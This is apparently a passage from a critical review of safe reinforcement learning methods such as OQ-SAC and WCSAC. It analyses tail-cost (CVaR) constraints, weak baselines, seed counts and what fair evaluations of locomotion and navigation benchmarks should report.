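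The rule that every seed must be safe is harder to pass with five seeds than with three. One of OQ-SAC's five Walker2d runs was unsafe. If Tetteh and Fleming had used only three of those five seeds, chosen at random, there would have been a 40% chance that all three runs were safe.

No method was tail-safe or achieved a useful return on any of the four navigation tasks. OQ-SAC, which penalises the tail, had a worse tail than SAC-Lagrangian on three of them.

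The SAC-Lagrangian result on HalfCheetah is a weak baseline. Its mean cost of 308 is 12 times the limit, and its CVaR has a standard deviation of 425 across three seeds. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* reports a mean cost of 7.2 and a return of 2,777 for SAC-Lagrangian on the same task with the same limit. OQ-SAC's large advantage on HalfCheetah may therefore come mostly from a badly trained baseline.

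### WCSAC with a fixed multiplier

In an appendix, Tetteh and Fleming also tested WCSAC on the four locomotion tasks, with three seeds each. They wrote their own version, which uses the Gaussian critic and α = 0.1 and, unlike the original, keeps λ at 5 throughout training. The last column gives the value they chose for OQ-SAC.

| Task | WCSAC return | WCSAC CVaR at 0.1 | λ in OQ-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
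| HalfCheetah | 2,756 | 0 | 25 |
| Ant | −683 | 4.5 | 20 |
| Walker2d | 481 | 34.3 | 20 |
| Hopper | 1,016 | 179.8 | 30 |

WCSAC was tail-safe on every seed in HalfCheetah and Ant, but not in Walker2d or Hopper. In Hopper, its average CVaR was more than seven times the limit.

These results are poor evidence about the original algorithm, which raises λ when the predicted tail cost exceeds the limit. Here λ stayed fixed at a quarter or less of OQ-SAC's value in every task. A larger λ might have made the Hopper policies safe.

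On Ant, the policies were safe but had a negative return, which a weak penalty can't explain. The Gaussian critic may have overestimated the risk, or training may have failed for another reason. In the tests in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, the quantile version of WCSAC with an adaptive multiplier did not have this problem. Its return on Ant was 2,846, with a mean cost of 10.6.

### Whether the tail penalty is needed

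Tetteh and Fleming tested which parts of OQ-SAC mattered by removing them one at a time on HalfCheetah and Hopper. The mean-cost version averages all 16 quantiles instead of the top four, so it penalizes the expected cost. The other version keeps the tail penalty but drops the exploratory shift. Each cell gives the mean return and CVaR at α = 0.1 for three seeds.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
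|---|---|---|
| Full OQ-SAC | 2,868 / 0 | 877 / 1.0 |
| Mean cost | 2,948 / 0 | 1,246 / 0.5 |
| No shift | 2,908 / 0 | 1,162 / 5.4 |

Every policy in the table was tail-safe. On Hopper, both reduced versions had higher returns than the full method, although the standard deviations of about 400 to 560 make this difference uncertain. On HalfCheetah, the full method was trained for only half as many steps, so its slightly lower return is weak evidence that it performs worse.

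The mean-cost version is an imperfect control because it still oversamples costly transitions, which can make its critics pessimistic, and still uses the hand-set λ. Nobody removed the tail penalty and the shift together. Even so, averaging only the worst quantiles was clearly unnecessary on these two tasks.

The size of λ may explain this. On HalfCheetah, the PPO-Lagrangian policies got 278 more reward than OQ-SAC with a mean cost of 548, or about 0.5 extra reward per unit of cost. OQ-SAC's λ subtracts 25 per unit. With a penalty that large, no violation is worthwhile, so the best policy runs just below the speed limit in every episode. When every episode has zero cost, the mean and the tail of the cost are both zero, and it makes no difference which one the algorithm penalises.

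Training with a stricter limit on mean cost also produced policies that met the tail limit. Tetteh and Fleming trained SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 25, 10 and 5 on expected cost, then tested the policies against the usual tail limit of 25. They used one seed for each setting and reported the tail-safe policy with the highest return.

- On HalfCheetah, SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe with an internal limit of 10 and earned 1,693. None of the PPO-Lagrangian policies was tail-safe.
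- On Hopper, both were tail-safe with an internal limit of 5. SAC-Lagrangian earned 1,000 and PPO-Lagrangian 1,319.

SAC-Lagrangian's return on HalfCheetah was 41% below OQ-SAC's, so lowering the limit reduced return there. On Hopper, both Lagrangian methods had higher returns than the full OQ-SAC. These results come from a single seed, so they show that a lower limit can work, but not how often.

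OQ-SAC's mean cost, averaged over seeds, was at most 2.4 in all four locomotion tasks. This is below 2.5, the threshold that guarantees a safe tail regardless of the cost distribution's shape.

On PointPush1, OQ-SAC's CVaR was about ten times its mean cost, so the worst tenth of episodes accounted for nearly all the cost. When a policy's cost is this concentrated, a limit on CVaR amounts to a stricter limit on the mean.

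None of the eight tasks shows a tail penalty succeeding where a well-set mean penalty fails, because both penalties worked on the locomotion tasks and no method worked on the navigation tasks. A CVaR limit should help most when a policy has to accept a lot of routine cost, and none of the successful policies had to.

### Why earlier navigation results looked better

Yang and colleagues reported in 2022 that the quantile version of WCSAC met its tail limit on both PointGoal1 and CarButton1. The two groups measured different things, so their results only appear to contradict each other.

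The earlier paper used α = 0.5, and the worst half of its episodes on PointGoal1 had an average cost of 22.6. If all of that cost fell in the worst tenth of all episodes, that tenth would average 113, about the same as the best tail that Tetteh and Fleming found on this task.

The mean in the 2022 paper makes such a bad tail impossible, though, if its figures are right. A mean of 20.8 implies that the better half of the episodes averaged 19.0. Every episode in the worse half then cost at least 19.0, and the worst tenth can average at most

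$$\frac{0.5 \times 22.6 - 0.4 \times 19.0}{0.1} = 37.$$

That would be a remarkably even cost for a robot whose map changes every time, which adds to the earlier suspicion that the paper's calculation averaged several episodes before ranking them. The original episode costs would show whether it did.

The two groups also calculated CVaR differently. Yang and colleagues pooled 1,000 episodes from ten policies and averaged the worst half. Tetteh and Fleming calculated CVaR for each policy and averaged the results. Suppose nine policies never incur a cost and a tenth costs 100 in every episode. At α = 0.1, the pooled CVaR is 100, but the average of the separate CVaRs is 10. Pooling can raise the figure but never lower it, so it can't explain why the 2022 results looked better.

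Training time is a more likely reason. Yang and colleagues trained for 4.5 million steps on these tasks, compared with a million in the newer study. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence. It tests two methods in which each violation reduces the reward at that step and the weight of later rewards. On PointGoal, neither method met the limit on mean cost after a million steps. After 3 million, the one based on soft actor-critic did, with a return of 18.1 and a mean cost of 23.3.

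Longer training also led to lower tail costs in experiments by McCarthy and colleagues. After 5 million steps on their modified PointGoal1, ORAC kept CVaR at α = 0.25 at the limit of 10, with a return only 7% below SAC-Lagrangian's. The episodes lasted 400 steps, and the experiment did not test CVaR for the worst 10%. Still, the result suggests that tail costs in navigation tasks can be controlled.

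The software seems to matter less, at least for SAC-Lagrangian on PointGoal1. Its return and mean cost were 23.1 and 40 in the 2022 paper, which used Safety Gym, and 25.4 and 48 in the newer study, which used Safety-Gymnasium. Returns for the on-policy methods differed much more between the two studies, falling from 21.5 to 2.9 for CPO and from 17.8 to 10.2 for PPO-Lagrangian, which fits with their need for more training data.

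The critics and multipliers also differed. Yang and colleagues used an adaptive λ and a network that can predict any quantile, while OQ-SAC keeps λ constant and predicts 16 fixed quantiles. More importantly, Tetteh and Fleming did not test either version of WCSAC on navigation, so their study does not refute the 2022 result. Their closest test was the nine runs with a quantile cost critic.

The studies largely agree on CarButton1, where no method in these comparisons has combined a high return with a safe tail. The safe version of WCSAC earned only 0.64 in 2022, and OQ-SAC earned −0.7 without being safe. Milosevic and colleagues found that, with fixed settings, their soft actor-critic method either broke the limit or lost its reward on CarButton.

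### Do safe episodes have to be common?

Tetteh and Fleming explain the difference between locomotion and navigation by how often a policy produces episodes that are both safe and rewarding. They ran one OQ-SAC policy for 200 episodes on each of several tasks. On HalfCheetah, every episode was safe, and the median return was 2,931. On Walker2d, 99.5% of episodes were safe, and those had a median return of 2,962. On PointGoal2, safe episodes earned almost nothing. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had a high return, but they made up only 7% of the total.

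Part of this explanation is true by definition. If the ten worst episodes out of 100 average at most 25, at least one of them must cost 25 or less, and the other 90 cost no more than that one, so at least 91 episodes are safe. Every tail-safe policy therefore has frequent safe episodes. The explanation would be more useful if someone could measure how common safe and rewarding episodes are before training succeeds or fails.

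Tetteh and Fleming also varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1 while keeping λ at 0.06. They trained one policy for each hazard count, all with the same seed.

| Hazards | Return | Safe episodes | Return in safe episodes | CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 28.0 | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | −0.4 | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 27.4 | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 27.7 | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 4.9 | 397.2 |

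Apart from the run with two hazards, the tail gets worse as hazards are added, while the return stays near 27 until there are sixteen. A robot that takes much the same routes regardless of the hazards would also produce this pattern. At λ = 0.06, the penalty for spending ten steps in a hazard equals only 0.6 of reward before discounting, so the robot has little reason to go around.

The experiment therefore shows how exposure to hazards affects cost at one low value of λ, but not whether the tail can be controlled. With one hazard, the ten unsafe episodes had an average cost of 40.9, and a moderately larger λ might have brought them below 25 with little loss of return. With eight hazards, a third of the episodes were safe and had an average return of 27.7, so many layouts allow both safety and a high return. Training with several values of λ at each number of hazards would show how much return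 the agent must give up to keep the tail safe.

The run with two hazards had the highest share of safe episodes in the table, but its return was negative and its CVaR was 116.2. Only six of its 100 episodes were unsafe, and those six must have had an average cost of at least 177. Results from a single seed can be unreliable, and another seed might have fitted the trend.

Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of cost structure and task type, since every success was in locomotion and every failure in navigation. Regardless of the cost distribution, locomotion is easier because a runner can see its own speed and slow down at once, while a robot in a hazard has to find its way out.

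### Comparisons by other groups

Several groups have used WCSAC as a baseline for their own methods. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared it with plain soft actor-critic on five Safety Gym tasks, ending each episode at the first violation. The table gives the return and violation rate, measured over 500 test episodes.

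| Task | SAC | WCSAC |
|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv | 2.8 / 4.3% | 2.9 / 0.8% |
| DynamicEnv | 17.4 / 51.9% | 19.0 / 6.9% |
| PointGoal1 | 12.6 / 75.3% | 7.8 / 5.5% |
| CarGoal1 | 16.7 / 73.0% | 18.7 / 3.5% |
| DoggoGoal1 | 17.0 / 90.8% | 1.1 / 1.3% |

WCSAC greatly reduced violations on every task. Its return was higher on three tasks, probably because an unsafe robot's episode ends early. On DoggoGoal1, which uses a four-legged robot, WCSAC was safe but made little progress on the task.

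This comparison is evidence for constraints in general, not for CVaR in particular, because it didn't include SAC-Lagrangian, which limits mean cost. An episode that ends at its first violation has a total cost of 0 or 1. If the probability of a violation, $p$, is at most 10%, CVaR at α = 0.1 is $10p$, so limiting CVaR is equivalent to limiting the mean cost.

Zhang and colleagues' method learns a recovery policy from stored data, then overrides dangerous actions. On PointGoal1, it earned a return of 14.1 with a violation rate of 3.5%, and had 236 violations during training compared with 5,739 for WCSAC. But that lower count excludes the violations in its 2 million stored transitions, which came partly from training an unconstrained agent and partly from random actions.

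In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) tested WCSAC at α = 0.5 on Circle2D, their own small task. The agent earns more the closer it gets to a point inside a forbidden region, and the best permitted spot lies in a corridor on the far side. They trained five methods with three seeds each. On the easiest of four levels, some runs of SAC-Lagrangian and of a version with a barrier penalty reached this corridor, but no WCSAC run did. On the second level, only the barrier version reached it within the cost limit, and on the two hardest levels no method did. WCSAC got stuck at a safe but poor solution, as it did in the guarded maze.

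WCSAC may also need more tuning than other algorithms. In the navigation experiments of *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it was the only one of five algorithms whose performance depended strongly on the learning rate. A comparison that uses one default setting for all methods could therefore understate its performance.

Two studies outside robotics have the same problem with baselines. Neither included SAC-Lagrangian, so their results can't separate the benefit of CVaR from that of an ordinary constraint. In *GIN*, Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested WCSAC in the CARLA driving simulator. It had a collision rate of 35% and reached its destination in 54% of episodes, compared with 44% and 48% for plain soft actor-critic, but it took 432 steps per successful trip instead of 366. Their extension of WCSAC, which predicts how nearby cars will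 move, raised the success rate to 76%, but a version without any cost constraint already reached 71%, so most of the gain came from a better description of traffic. In *Generalizable Resource Scaling of 5G Slices using Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Sulaiman, Ahmadi and colleagues (2023) used WCSAC with α = 0.1 to allocate bandwidth in a mobile network, where at most 10% of traffic could receive poor service. On heavier traffic than in the original data, poor service affected 7.2% of traffic under WCSAC and 44.5% under CPO, but the CPO agent had trained on a single traffic pattern and WCSAC on random ones. A second CPO agent, trained on random traffic with an extra penalty for large violations, kept the figure to 9.0% and used slightly less bandwidth than WCSAC (53.9% against 56%). On the original traffic, WCSAC met the limit with 39% of the bandwidth, while the second CPO agent used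 52.5%.

### What a fair comparison must report

A comparison of risk-sensitive methods should include the same algorithm at α = 1, with the same critic, sampling of stored data and freedom to tune λ. It should also include a version that limits mean cost, run at several lower limits. Without these two controls, readers can't rule out that a safer tail came from a better critic or from more caution overall. On navigation tasks, a robot that stands still would be a useful third control, because any policy with less reward and more cost than this robot has failed to learn.

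A comparison has to measure return and tail cost on the same episodes, and report the mean cost, the risk level and whether the policy sampled its actions. Results at several cost limits are more informative than results at one, since two methods may differ only in how cautious they are at a single limit. *SGPC* (2026), a study of off-policy methods on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, uses limits of 25, 15 and 5 for this reason. A method with a fixed λ can be tested at several values of λ instead. The number of training steps matters as much as the choice of algorithm, because the ranking of methods after one million steps can change by three million.

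Small tests can miss rare accidents. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of an accident with a cost of 300 and otherwise incurs no cost. Its true CVaR at α = 0.1 is 30, which is over the limit, but 37% of tests with 100 episodes would contain no accident and give a CVaR of 0. A test with 1,000 episodes would almost certainly include an accident. That takes up to a million steps, as many as Tetteh and Fleming used for training, though testing doesn't require updating the networks.

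More test episodes don't replace more training runs. If a method produces an unsafe policy in one of every three training runs on average, all three policies in a three-seed evaluation will be safe about 30% of the time. Publishing the safety cost of every episode for every seed would let readers calculate CVaR at any α, pool the policies or analyze them separately, and see whether one bad run caused the tail.

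Total cost also does not show how violations are spread over an episode. Eckel and colleagues propose measuring the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps as a share of the episode. In one of their examples, two paths have similar total costs, but the longest run is eight steps on one and three on the other. A robot that briefly touches the edge of a hazard 25 times has the same episode cost as one that stays inside for 25 steps, so limits on the mean or CVaR of that cost do not distinguish them. They apply their measure during training, which captures harm that a table of final policies would omit.
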